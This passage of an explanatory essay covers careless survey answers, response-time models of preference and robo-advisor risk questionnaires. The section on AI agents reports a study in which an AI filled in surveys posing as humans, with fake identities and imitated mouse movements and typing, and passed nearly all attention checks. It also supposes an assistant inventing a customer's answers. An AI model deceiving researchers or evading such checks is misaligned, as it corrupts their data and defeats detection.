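Researchers can instead tell people to be careless, but this method led to a dispute. In an earlier study, from 2020, Goldammer's group concluded that the longest run and variability did not work as signs of carelessness. Denison and Wiernik objected that the instructions had made this result almost inevitable. One group had to give the opposite of their real answer, which they could do only by reading the question. Another group alternated between pages where they answered honestly and pages where they could choose any option. Both instructions produce erratic answers and give no one a reason to straightline, so an index that measures sameness will not detect them.

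Denison and Wiernik are right about this. In an earlier study they cite, 3.5% of participants chose the same option repeatedly, so an analyst who dropped these indices because of the 2020 experiment would miss such participants. They suggest giving participants a realistic goal instead, such as finishing as quickly as possible while appearing careful.

The 2024 experiment used an instruction of this kind. In it, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated his personality on 60 items. A third answered honestly, another third answered honestly for the first 40 items and carelessly for the last 20, and the rest answered carelessly throughout. The careless groups were told to finish the survey as fast as they could without being caught.

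The table gives the *area under the curve* for each index. This is the probability that a randomly chosen careless person gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen careful one. An index no better than chance would have a value of 0.5, and a perfect index would have a value of 1.

| Index | Careless for the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odd consistency (many random splits) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
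| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Person fit (Guttman errors or l_z) | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Person-total correlation | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Psychometric antonyms | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Three bogus items | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Longest run | no better than chance | 0.64 |
| Low variability | no better than chance | 0.62 |

The longest run and variability did detect people who were careless throughout, though not well. This supports part of Denison and Wiernik's objection but does not settle how useful the two indices are in practice. People who are trying not to get caught have a good reason to avoid straightlining. A customer hurrying through a sign-up form has no researcher to fool, so she may straightline more than the conscripts did.

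Bogus items did worse than most of the statistical indices at detecting people who were careless for only part of the survey. The three items appeared at random points, so many participants probably saw them while still answering honestly. Person-fit statistics detected partial carelessness better than total carelessness, probably because the honest answers determine the estimated trait and the careless ones then deviate from it. When all the answers are careless, the model has only those answers to estimate the trait from.

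Instructions to answer carelessly can also fail. Biemann and colleagues told about half of their Mechanical Turk workers to answer without effort, but this barely changed their answers. When asked later whether they had received such an instruction, the two groups gave almost the same average answer (3.30 and 3.21 on a five-point scale). Many had presumably not read it, which was itself careless but made them unusable as an experimental group.

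The indices also differ in whom they flag as careless. In the Mechanical Turk study, Laz.R had a correlation of 0.66 in absolute size with variability, but only 0.10 with psychometric synonyms. The indices may therefore detect different behaviour, which is a good reason to combine them. Goldammer and colleagues combined all their effective statistical indices, including response time, in one model. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of careful people, the model caught 73% of those who were careless throughout, compared with 47% for the bogus items. For partial carelessness, the figures were 69% and 35%. They apparently tested the model on the same people they had fitted it to, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. It also needed 60 answers from each person.

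### How many flags are false alarms?

Suppose 1,000 users fill in a form and 100 of them are careless. An index that catches 60% of the careless users and wrongly flags 5% of the careful ones would flag 60 careless users and 45 careful ones. So 43% of the users it flags would be careful, and it would miss 40 careless users.

This happens because careful users far outnumber careless ones. If only 3% of users are careless, the same index flags 18 careless users and about 49 careful ones, so most flags are wrong. A product that took its cut-off from a study with many careless respondents could flag mostly careful customers.

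A stricter cut-off can help a lot if the index is good enough. When Goldammer and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, their combined model still caught 66% of the conscripts who were careless throughout. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them careless, that would mean 66 true flags and 9 false alarms. The bogus items caught only 16% at the same false-alarm rate, which would mean 16 true flags and 9 false alarms.

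*Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* recommends using several indices in sequence, each to remove the kind of carelessness it detects best. But three independent indices that each wrongly flag 5% of careful people will together flag about 14% of them, or 128 out of 900. Requiring at least two of the three to agree would reduce this to about 7 people, but it would miss straightliners flagged only by the longest-run index.

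Some people are also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged as careless. Someone reading in a second language may miss the "not" in a reversed question and contradict herself even though she is trying hard. An older user with poor eyesight or unsteady hands may tap the option next to the one she meant. Mahalanobis distance flags unusual answers, so it can flag people whose unusual views are real, like the firefighter. Biemann and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on it may throw out accurate and interesting respondents.

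An average false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate in one group. If 100 of the 900 careful users read in a second language and the index wrongly flagged 15% of them, they would account for a third of the 45 false alarms, although they make up only a ninth of careful users. Goldammer and colleagues' false-alarm rates come from German-speaking conscripts, nearly all men, with an average age of 20. The same cut-offs might give different rates among a broker's customers.

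Excluding flagged people can distort results in the same way. The full title of a study of health inequalities, *Inequalities in the health survey using validation question to filter insufficient effort*, includes the question of whether such filtering reduces overestimated effects or creates selection bias. If people who struggle with the questions are also in worse health, removing them makes the population look healthier than it is.

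Attention checks avoid some of these problems because everyone should give the same answer, but careful people can fail them too. Participants in an earlier study had found valid reasons for agreeing with some bogus items, so Goldammer and colleagues chose three for which participants had found none. Checks can also offend some careful respondents, who take them as a sign of distrust.

### When an AI agent fills in the form

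All of these methods assume that a person produced the answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that fills in online surveys. It ran mainly on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. For each survey, the program gave the agent a random identity (age, education, income and home state) and a memory of its earlier answers. The program also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and made and corrected typing errors.

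The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, failing about 12. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It handled reversed items correctly, and its answers fit its identity. For example, older personas had more children, but personas over 65 spent no time at their children's sports events.

These results leave little for content-based indices to detect. A language model that has access to its earlier answers can answer more consistently than a tired person. On one psychological scale, its answers had a reliability of 0.99, which is suspiciously high. On another, about the wish for chaos, reliability was only 0.49, because the model never agreed with two of the items, whatever identity it was given. Westwood suspects that its safety training was partly responsible.

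Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that an agent can complete a survey when a person gives it the link. They argue that Westwood did not show that agents could join a survey company's panel, build up a credible history and take part repeatedly undetected. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot check the results. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

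Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a later study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI answers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In a test, Prolific's detection tool had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by humans. Westwood replied that nobody outside the company could verify this because Prolific had not shared the tool with other researchers. The sample also consisted of people with high approval ratings, so it probably shows online surveys at their best.

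The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, they did better than humans on nearly all measures of quality. Consistency checks may therefore catch crude bots and many careless people but miss capable AI agents. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes finding that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and were filling in surveys for money.

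The debate is about fraud, but an AI agent could also answer a broker's questions with its user's permission. Ruth might ask her assistant to complete the form because she finds it boring. This requires only the simple case that Rothschild and colleagues accept is possible, not infiltrating a panel. People already delegate in smaller ways. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions.

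What the broker learns would depend on what information the assistant has about Ruth. If that includes her savings plan and the flat she wants to buy next spring, the assistant's answers could be better than her own two-second taps. If it has only her age and income, it may invent a plausible customer and answer consistently as that customer. The form would then record the invented customer's risk tolerance, or one that reflects the model's own leanings, as with the chaos items. These answers would still pass the attention checks and be consistent on the reversed questions.

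## Does a fast answer mean carelessness, impulse or a firm preference?

Ruth tapped "buy a lot more" two seconds after the question appeared. Survey researchers treat answers that fast as a warning sign, because reading a question, searching one's memory and choosing an option all take time. Decision scientists often treat a fast choice as a sign of strong preference, because people hesitate longest when they like two options about equally. A broker that followed the survey researchers would discount Ruth's answer, and one that followed the decision scientists would give it extra weight.

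### Cut-offs in seconds

The simplest rule flags anyone who spends less than a set time on each question. Many researchers use two seconds, a cutoff that began as one team's educated guess in 2012 about how long a careful answer takes.

Small changes to the cut-off can greatly change how many people are flagged. In *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,847 German students' answers to the background questionnaire of PISA 2015, an international school assessment. They used seven questions on environmental awareness and five on enjoyment of science. Sixty-four students averaged less than one second per question, and 401 averaged less than two. When the researchers added checks for long runs and unusual answers, a cautious set of cut-offs flagged 9.9% of students and a less cautious set flagged 22.8%.

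No single cut-off could have separated the two groups cleanly. The typical answer took 2.5 seconds, and the researchers later estimated that a typical careless answer took 2.1. On that estimate, a two-second limit for single answers would miss more than half of the careless ones.

### Combining time with content

Ulitzsch and colleagues proposed an alternative without a cut-off, called a *mixture model*. It treats the data as a blend of careful and careless answering and estimates how likely each is. The model assumes that a student is either careful or careless for a whole screen of questions, but can switch between screens. If an app shows one question per screen, as Ruth's might, the model can give a separate estimate for each answer.

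Careful answers depend on the student's own views. Careless answers follow fixed probabilities (so much for the first option, so much for the second) whatever the question is. The model also has a formula for the time *t* that each kind of answer takes:

careless: ln t = β + noise

careful: ln t = β + β* − τ − γd + noise

Here β is the typical time for a careless answer, on a logarithmic scale, and β*, which cannot be negative, is the extra time that a careful answer to this question needs. A student who generally works quickly has a high τ. The last term allows for firm views. In it, *d* is the distance between the student's view and the middle of the scale for that question, and γ measures how much this distance speeds up the answer. The survey researchers' model therefore includes the decision scientists' idea that people answer faster when they are sure.

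Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers are careless, and that half of the careless customers and 10% of the careful ones answer within two seconds. Then 50 careless customers and 90 careful ones answer fast, so a fast answer has about a 36% chance of being careless.

Suppose one of these fast customers chose the boldest option after four cautious answers. Someone tapping at random picks that option 20% of the time, but a careful person who had given such cautious answers might pick it only 2% of the time. The chance that this customer answered carelessly therefore rises to 85%. If the four earlier answers had been bold, a careful person might pick the boldest option half the time, and the chance of carelessness would fall to 18%.

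In the PISA data, the model classified 6.3% of answers as careless, including 8.0% on the environmental screen and 3.9% on the science screen. Firm views sped people up only slightly: a view one standard deviation further from the middle cut the time of a careful answer by about 4%. Careful answers were not always slower than careless ones, since the model estimated no difference in typical time for the last question on the environmental screen.

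These estimates depend on precise timing. When the researchers simulated data in which 5% of people were careless, a version of the model given only the total time per screen estimated 9.4%. Nobody knows which of the PISA students were actually careless, so the real data can't be used to check how often the model was right. The model's results broadly agreed with those from the cut-offs, but this is weak support because both methods use response time.

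The model also has no category for hasty answers. It treats careless answers as unrelated to the person's views, but someone who reads the question and answers on impulse may still reveal something about what they want.

### Why a firm preference can be fast

Decision scientists often explain fast choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, which goes back to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's 1978 work on memory. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two portfolios, A and B. The model represents her leaning as a point that starts at zero and moves as she thinks. It drifts towards A or B at an average rate *v*, with random jitter. She chooses A if the point reaches a barrier at +*a*, and B if it reaches one at −*a*.

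The drift *v* represents how much more she likes A than B. The barrier *a* represents caution: someone with a high barrier needs more evidence before choosing. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If the jitter has a standard size, then

average choice = tanh(av)

average time = (a/v) tanh(av)

Dividing the first by the second gives

average choice / average time = v/a

When Ruth chooses, the point is at either +*a* or −*a*, so its average final position is *a* times the average choice. The jitter averages out to zero, so the average final position also equals *v* times the average time. Setting the two equal gives the ratio.

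The table compares three people. The first two have the same barrier, but one has a strong preference and the other a weak one. The last also has a weak preference but decides on less evidence.

| Person | v | a | Chooses A | Average choice | Average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2.00 |
| Weak preference | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.197 | 0.987 | 0.20 |
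| Weak preference, low caution | 0.2 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.139 | 0.487 | 0.29 |

The person with the strong preference takes about half as long to choose as the person with a weak preference and the same barrier. But the incautious person is just as fast, despite having almost no preference, so a single fast choice of A could easily come from either. We can distinguish them only by repeated choices, because the person with the strong preference chooses A nearly every time and the incautious person little more than half the time.

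Response time is most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. When *v* rises from 2 to 3, the share of choices for A rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Twenty answers would often all be A in both cases, so they would barely show which preference was stronger. But the average time falls from 0.48 to 0.33. According to the model, choices and times together carry over 30 times as much information about a preference of this strength as choices alone. When *v* is 0.2, the times add almost nothing.

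### Learning preferences from fewer answers

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to help a system find a person's favourite option in a limited time. The paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip most of the products it recommends. The skips all look alike, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. For each question, the method divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a linear model that predicts this ratio from the features of the options.

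The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three datasets of real choices, then tested the method on choices and response times simulated from those models. In one dataset, 42 people chose between gambles that each gave an equal chance of two foods, and in another, 31 people compared snacks. The method picked the wrong favourite less often than the same system using choices alone. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes, and the simulation did not include boredom.

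A different problem arises when each question has only one answer, as is common in the data used to train language models. There is then no average time to divide by, so the system has to estimate one from other questions, and mistakes in that estimate distort the preferences it learns. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a correction for this. Training minimises the average of

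(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

where *Y* is the choice, *T* the observed time, *t* the estimated average time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the preference and *r* the final one. Without the middle term, an error in *t* would pass straight into *r*. With it, small errors in *t* and r₀ largely cancel out, and only much smaller effects remain.

For linear models, the researchers proved that the uncertainty of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the uncertainty of their own estimate grows only linearly. They also tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, where it predicted preferences more accurately than a method that used only choices. The choices and response times in this test were again simulated.

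Response times may also help when many anonymous people answer and their preferences differ. A standard model fitted to pooled choices can give the wrong average preference however much data it has. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved that response times can remove this error if everyone has the same barrier. They also tested the method on recorded response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the similarity between their estimate and the average of the individual estimates was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. Without response times, the similarity levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

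*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot learn to adapt to every new person from a few of their choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same barrier, but Li and colleagues estimated barriers from 0.7 to 2.5 for the 42 people in the food experiment. In the drift-diffusion model, someone with barrier a and no preference takes a² seconds on average to decide, so the least cautious person would take about half a second and the most cautious about six. A system that assumed the same barrier for both would mistake the first person's haste for a strong preference.

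### A test with real raters

A person who is slow at everything can appear to have weak preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this problem by comparing each person's response times only with their own. The method sorts one person's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the model to predict a larger difference between the options when the answer was faster. It uses only the order of the times. In simulations where people worked at different speeds, the method matched a model trained on choices alone with 61% to 83% as much data.

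It failed with real response times. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared about 10,000 pairs of AI responses, and tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Information used in training | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Choices and agreement between raters | 55.6% |
| Choices alone | 52.6% |
| Choices and random strength rankings | 47.7% |
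| Choices and response times | 47.2% |

Real response times did no better than random numbers. The method worked with rater agreement, which suggests that it can work with a good measure of preference strength and that the times themselves were probably the problem. The recorded times also included the time raters spent explaining their choices and judging how helpful, truthful and harmless each response was. Faster answers went with stronger agreement between raters, but the correlation was only −0.08 for a typical rater. Response times correlated much more strongly with the length of the text (0.47).

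MultiPref is a hard test because of those extra tasks, and a simple choice between two options might give less noisy response times. Still, it is the only one of these tests to train a model of preferences about AI responses on real people's response times, and the large gains all come from simulations.

### What a careless click does

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that their method may also have failed because some fast raters did poor work. It would have treated those raters' answers as strong preferences. Comparing each rater only with themselves removes differences in general speed but not lapses of attention. If a rater reads nine pairs carefully and clicks through the tenth, the method will treat the tenth as their strongest preference.

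The method of Echenique and colleagues gives very fast answers even more influence. It multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on the response time t, and for short times the weight is roughly proportional to 1/t. With a barrier of 1, an answer after 0.5 units of time has a weight of about 1, and an answer after 0.1 units has a weight of about 9. One careless click at 0.1 can therefore cancel about nine honest choices of the other option made at 0.5.

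Li and colleagues average many answers before dividing, which gives some protection against careless answers. The person in the table with a weak preference and normal caution has a true ratio of 0.20. If 10% of their answers are careless clicks lasting 0.05 units, and those clicks are random, the ratio stays at about 0.20 because the average choice and the average time each fall by about a tenth. If the careless clicks all land on A because it is at the top, the ratio rises to 0.31.

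Averaging cannot help if a person answers every question carelessly. Someone who always taps A after 0.05 units has a ratio of 20, ten times that of the person with the strong preference. If Ruth is tapping through her form this way, a system built on this model would rate her preferences as extremely strong.

Li and colleagues say that wandering attention among paid online workers limits their approach, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers. A broker could instead discard answers given in less than some minimum time, but a minimum high enough to remove most careless clicks would also remove many answers that reflect the firmest preferences, which are the answers these methods learn most from.

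### Asking again

Repeating a question can help distinguish cases that response time alone cannot. The broker might ask Ruth about the fall in value again a few screens later, in different words. It could also reverse the order of the options to catch anyone who always taps the same place. If she has a firm view, she should give much the same answer.

Suppose 100 customers answer within two seconds, of whom 60 have a firm view and 40 tap at random. When asked again, 80% of those with a firm view and 20% of the random tappers repeat their first choice from the five options. Of the 56 customers who repeat their answer, 48 (86%) have a firm view, compared with 60% of the whole group. Of the 44 who change their answer, 32 (73%) tapped at random. The other 12 have a firm view, and most of them probably moved by only one option, so the broker should also look at the size of the change.

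| Speed | Second answer | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Same | Firm preference | The same impulse twice, a shaded answer, or a remembered one |
| Fast | Different | Carelessness | A weak preference and little caution |
| Slow | Same | A considered preference | A firm preference and slow reading |
| Slow | Different | An unformed preference | A near tie, confusion, or an interruption |

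Giving the same answer twice is weaker evidence of a firm preference when the same thing would come to mind both times. If the first question reminded Ruth of her brother's lucky purchase, the second may well remind her of it too. She would then be fast and consistent but still hasty. The repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for raters have the same limitation.

### Does haste change how much risk people take?

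The drift-diffusion model represents haste as a low barrier. A hasty person stops thinking sooner and makes more mistakes, but still chooses the option they prefer more often than not. Suppose somebody prefers a safe portfolio to a risky one, and their drift toward the safe one is 0.8. With a barrier of 1.5, they choose the risky one 8% of the time. If a deadline lowers the barrier to 0.5, they choose it 31% of the time. They seem bolder, although their preference has not changed. Under the same deadline, a person who prefers the risky portfolio would seem more cautious.

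But a first impulse may also bias people towards one option. Ruth thinks of her brother first and of her deposit ten minutes later, so her drift is towards risk at first and away from it later. The basic model cannot represent this change because its drift is constant. If many people's first thoughts favour the same option, hasty answers will contain systematic error.

Researchers can test how hurrying affects answers by randomly assigning some people to hurry. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, ran experiments on financial risk with more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait at least 7 or 20 seconds. The researchers estimated random error separately from risk preference so that they would not mistake extra errors under time pressure for a change in preference.

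People under time pressure took less risk when they stood to gain money and more risk when they stood to lose it, and the result for losses was stronger and more robust. Time pressure therefore strengthened the *reflection effect*, in which people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. It did not make people generally bolder or more timid.

Ruth's question describes a loss, so this result gives some reason to suspect that a hurried answer would be bolder than a considered one. But it doesn't justify a fixed correction, such as subtracting a point from every fast answer. The participants chose between gambles, whereas Ruth is predicting how she would behave after a fall in the market. They were also made to hurry or wait, while Ruth chose her own pace. Some customers who answer quickly by choice, like the veteran trader, already know what they want, and subtracting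 a point would make their answers less accurate.

### Reading speed, devices and familiarity

Even a perfectly recorded response time includes reading time as well as the decision. Ruth's question has 16 words and its options have 13. At four words a second, a fairly normal reading speed, she would need about seven seconds to read them all, so she almost certainly did not read every word in the two seconds she took. A two-second cut-off, which researchers chose for short survey statements, would be too low for a question like hers.

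People also need time to take in a question and to move a hand. In the food experiment, Li and colleagues estimated that this took between 0.2 and 1.9 seconds, depending on the person. With text, this time is harder to separate from the time spent deciding, because a longer question takes longer to read. Correcting for length does not always help. In MultiPref, raters agreed slightly less about longer texts, so when Kaufmann and colleagues compared only texts of similar length, the already weak correlation between time and agreement shrank from −0.08 to −0.05.

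The form's layout also affects response times. If all five questions appear on one screen, a careful customer may read them all, decide, and then tap five answers quickly. Ulitzsch and colleagues warn that this produces a long time before the first answer and very short times after it, which can look like carelessness. Very long times are also ambiguous, because a customer may be thinking hard or may have switched to another app and then come back and tapped any answer. A phone user whose thumb is already near an option can answer faster than a mouse user, while a slow connection can add to the recorded time if the clock starts before the question appears.

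Familiarity can make a careful answer much faster. The customer with fifteen years of trading experience may have seen a dozen forms like this one, recognise the question from the words "lost a fifth", and know where the boldest option usually is. He could answer in two seconds without reading all 29 words. If this broker has put the options in the opposite order, the customer will choose "sell everything" by mistake.

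## What happens when robo-advisors act on questionnaire answers?

A robo-advisor is an automated service that asks clients about their finances and attitude to risk, then recommends or manages a portfolio. If a client with fifteen years of trading experience taps the answer "sell everything" by mistake, the robo-advisor will probably treat it like any other answer.

### From answers to a portfolio

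*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a leading Chinese robo-advisor with about 150,000 clients scores its questionnaire. New clients answer 11 questions on topics such as income, debts, investment experience and desired returns. Each answer earns points, and the total puts the client in one of five risk categories: C1 (18 to 19 points), C2 (20 to 28), C3 (29 to 38), C4 (39 to 68) or C5 (69 to 89).

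The cut-offs make some points matter far more than others. Clients with 39 and 68 points are both in C4, but one more point would move the client with 68 into C5. The average score in the researchers' trial was 67, so many clients were close to the C5 cut-off.

A client's category limits what they can buy. The firm rates its products from R1 to R5, and a C4 client who wants an R5 product must normally retake the questionnaire and reach C5 first. The category also affects what the firm suggests. The firm offers three ready-made strategies and tells C5 clients that their risk profile is "Aggressive", which is also the name of the riskiest strategy.

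| Strategy | Chinese and US shares | Alternative investments | Money market funds | Chinese government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 47% | 25% | 18% | 10% |
| Balanced | 33% | 20% | 12% | 35% |
| Stable | 24% | 10% | 6% | 60% |

A single answer can override the total. One question offers five combinations of risk and return, from a 4% return with no loss to a 30% return with a possible loss of 40%. Anyone who picks the safest combination goes into C1, whatever their other answers. In slides for a talk on the same study, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that C1 clients cannot invest in shares. One careless tap could keep a wealthy and experienced investor from investing in shares until they retook the questionnaire.

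Adding up points can also hide contradictions. On Ruth's form, the answers 5, 5, 1, 1, 3 add up to 15, and so do five answers of 3. A customer who contradicted herself would get the same portfolio as one who chose the middle option every time.

### Which questions matter

Scherer and Lehner (2022), in *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, wrote a program that filled in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisors. It submitted about 243,000 combinations of answers and recorded the portfolio each one produced. For each firm, they then fitted a model that predicted the portfolio's share of risky assets from the answers. To measure how much a question mattered, they shuffled its answers at random and checked how much worse the predictions became.

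A question about risk aversion affected the portfolio most at 12 of the 16 firms, a question about experience at three, and a question about investment goals at one. At three firms, risk aversion alone determined the portfolio. The client's wealth made little difference at any firm, although all 16 asked how much the client wanted to invest.

At Scalable Capital, the largest firm in the sample, the model's coefficients imply that choosing the highest acceptable fluctuation instead of the lowest raised the share of risky assets by about 56 percentage points. Choosing the longest time horizon instead of the shortest raised it by only 1.4 points. A careless answer about fluctuation could therefore change a client's portfolio far more than a careless answer about the time horizon.

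An older audit, by Tertilt and Scholz, covered 13 robo-advisors in Germany, Britain and the United States in 2016. According to *An Evaluation of Robo-Advisor Risk Assessment Questionnaires in Selected Asia Pacific Economies* (Lai and Chow, 2023), these firms asked ten questions on average, but only about 60% of the questions affected the result. Lai and Chow conclude that most of the 30 firms they studied also ignored some answers. Their evidence is weaker because they looked for correlations between answers and portfolios within each economy, and their sample included only two firms from Hong Kong and two from South Korea. Two firms give only two data points for each type of investor, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

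A question that doesn't affect the portfolio may still be useful for spotting contradictions. But if a score depends on only two or three answers, random errors have little chance to cancel out. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a summary of the Tertilt and Scholz audit, reports that most of the questionnaires fell below the required level of *Cronbach's alpha*. This number estimates how reliably a set of questions measures one thing. If there are *k* questions and the average correlation between them is *r*, then, with all questions on the same scale,

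α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If answers to different questions have an average correlation of 0.3, Cronbach's alpha is 0.81 for ten questions, 0.68 for five and 0.46 for two. Researchers often look for at least 0.7. A low alpha is not always a fault, because a sensible form may ask about both risk tolerance and debts, and those answers need not agree. A low alpha among the risk tolerance questions is more worrying, since those usually matter most.

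### One investor, many portfolios

Even a client who answered carefully would get very different advice from different firms. Boreiko and Massarotti (2020), in *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, invented three investors with different attitudes to risk and entered their details at 53 robo-advisors in the United States and Germany. The table shows the share of the portfolio that the firms recommended putting into equities (company shares).

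| Investor | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |

On average, the firms gave different recommendations to the three investors, but the type of investor explained only 28% of the variation in recommendations. Adding facts about the firm, such as its country and the mix of funds it offered, raised this to 58%. Firms that offered relatively more equity funds recommended more equities, so the advice depended partly on the firm's own products.

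The invented investors may account for some of the spread. Each was 48 years old and saving for retirement, but had an investment horizon of only three to five years. One firm might have recommended bonds because of the short horizon, while another might have recommended equities because retirement was still far off.

However, the European investors' group BETTER FINANCE found a similar range with different invented clients. In its *Robo-Advice 5.0* (2020), recommendations for the same investor ranged from 9% to 95% in equities. Some disagreement is unavoidable because firms offer different portfolios. In Scherer and Lehner's data, every portfolio at the German firm Growney had at least 30% in risky assets, while none at its competitor Navigator had more than 63%. Ruth's choice of firm could therefore change her portfolio as much as a careless answer could.

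### The same options in the opposite order

A *response-order effect* is a change in answers caused only by the order in which the options appear. Yan and colleagues first looked for one in a survey of 3,146 members of the American Association of Individual Investors, in the week before the 2020 presidential election. About 90% of the respondents were over 60, and 92% had been investing for more than 20 years. All received the same 17 questions, but a random half saw every list of options in reverse order.

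One question was how far a $100,000 investment could fall in a year before respondents could no longer tolerate the loss. The options were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The share of respondents who chose 40% rose from 28% when it was listed last to 39% when it was listed first. The order of the options had a larger effect on a question about how long respondents planned to invest. The longest option, "Beyond my lifespan", was chosen by 35% when it was listed last and 50% when it was listed first. Robo-advisors often use both questions.

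These investors had nothing at stake, so the researchers ran a preregistered trial at the Chinese robo-advisor. Clients with even account numbers saw the most cautious option first in each list, and clients with odd numbers saw the boldest first. Of the 7,141 participants, 5,818 were existing clients who retook the questionnaire after the firm prompted 10,000 to do so. The rest were new clients who joined between late October and late December 2024.

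| | Cautious option first | Boldest option first |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| Average risk score | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| Clients in C1 | 161 (4.5%) | 78 (2.2%) |
| Clients in C5 | 1,697 (47.9%) | 2,035 (56.5%) |

Listing the boldest option first raised the average score by 3.35 points (standard error 0.31). This increase was only about a quarter of the standard deviation between clients, but it pushed many people into the top category because the average was so close to the cut-off of 69. As a check, the researchers compared clients with odd and even account numbers among 3,142 who joined after the trial, when the order no longer depended on the account number, and found no clear difference.

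Ruth's form listed the most cautious option first, so an order effect like this one would have made her more likely to choose "sell everything". It can't explain why she chose "buy a lot more".

The existing clients' average score rose from 49.7 before the trial to 68.0 by April 2025. This rise of 18 points is more than five times the order effect, so something else must have contributed, but the paper doesn't explain what. Clients may have become richer or more experienced, or learned that a high score gives access to more products. The firm may also have changed its questionnaire. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two orders fair, but clients typically retake the questionnaire only every two years, so their scores could be badly out of date.

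### What happened to the money

During the trial, 1,746 clients bought robo-advised products, spending an average of 27,830 yuan (about $4,000). Among these buyers, those who had seen the boldest options first put 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy. Clients who chose products for themselves also put 3,090 yuan more into the riskiest ones if they had seen the boldest options first.

Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the Aggressive strategy runs from about 30 to 6,500 yuan, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. The interval for the riskiest self-chosen products includes zero.

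Clients who saw the boldest options first were also 2.54 percentage points less likely to buy any robo-advised products, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 4.6 points. The firm's purchase limits cannot explain this, because people in higher categories face fewer restrictions. Yan and colleagues suggest that some clients bought nothing because the firm steered them towards a strategy they found too risky. If so, an inflated risk score may stop a cautious person from investing at all.

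This result also makes the 3,280 yuan harder to interpret. The order of the options changed who invested, so the two groups of buyers may no longer be comparable. If the most cautious people in one group dropped out, the average amount the remaining buyers put into the Aggressive strategy could rise even if none of them had changed their minds.

One way around this is to divide the total spent on robo-advised products by the number of clients in the group, including those who bought nothing. This gives about 6,600 yuan per client with the cautious options first and 7,000 with the boldest first. Spending varied so much between clients that this difference could easily be due to chance. These averages also don't show how much of the money went into the riskiest strategy.

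Yan and colleagues also estimated that people moved into C5 by the order of the options put 44,260 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy as a result. This is well above the average buyer's total spending on robo-advised products. The figure is so large because only about 7 in 100 buyers changed category, and the method attributes the whole difference between the groups to them. The estimate is very imprecise, and it would be too high if the order also changed who invested.

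The trial is therefore strong evidence that the order of options changes risk scores and categories, but much weaker evidence about how much money moves as a result. Yan and colleagues expect a larger effect in the United States, where robo-advisors usually invest automatically once a client has answered the questions and set up an account. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also warn that a firm could exploit the effect. A firm that earns more from risky products could list the boldest options first, and its records would still show that the clients had chosen them.

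The researchers also conclude, more broadly, that even purchases with real money do not reveal a fixed risk tolerance. But this firm restricts what people in each category can buy, so someone who buys a riskier product after moving up a category may have wanted it all along.

### Uncertainty or inattention?

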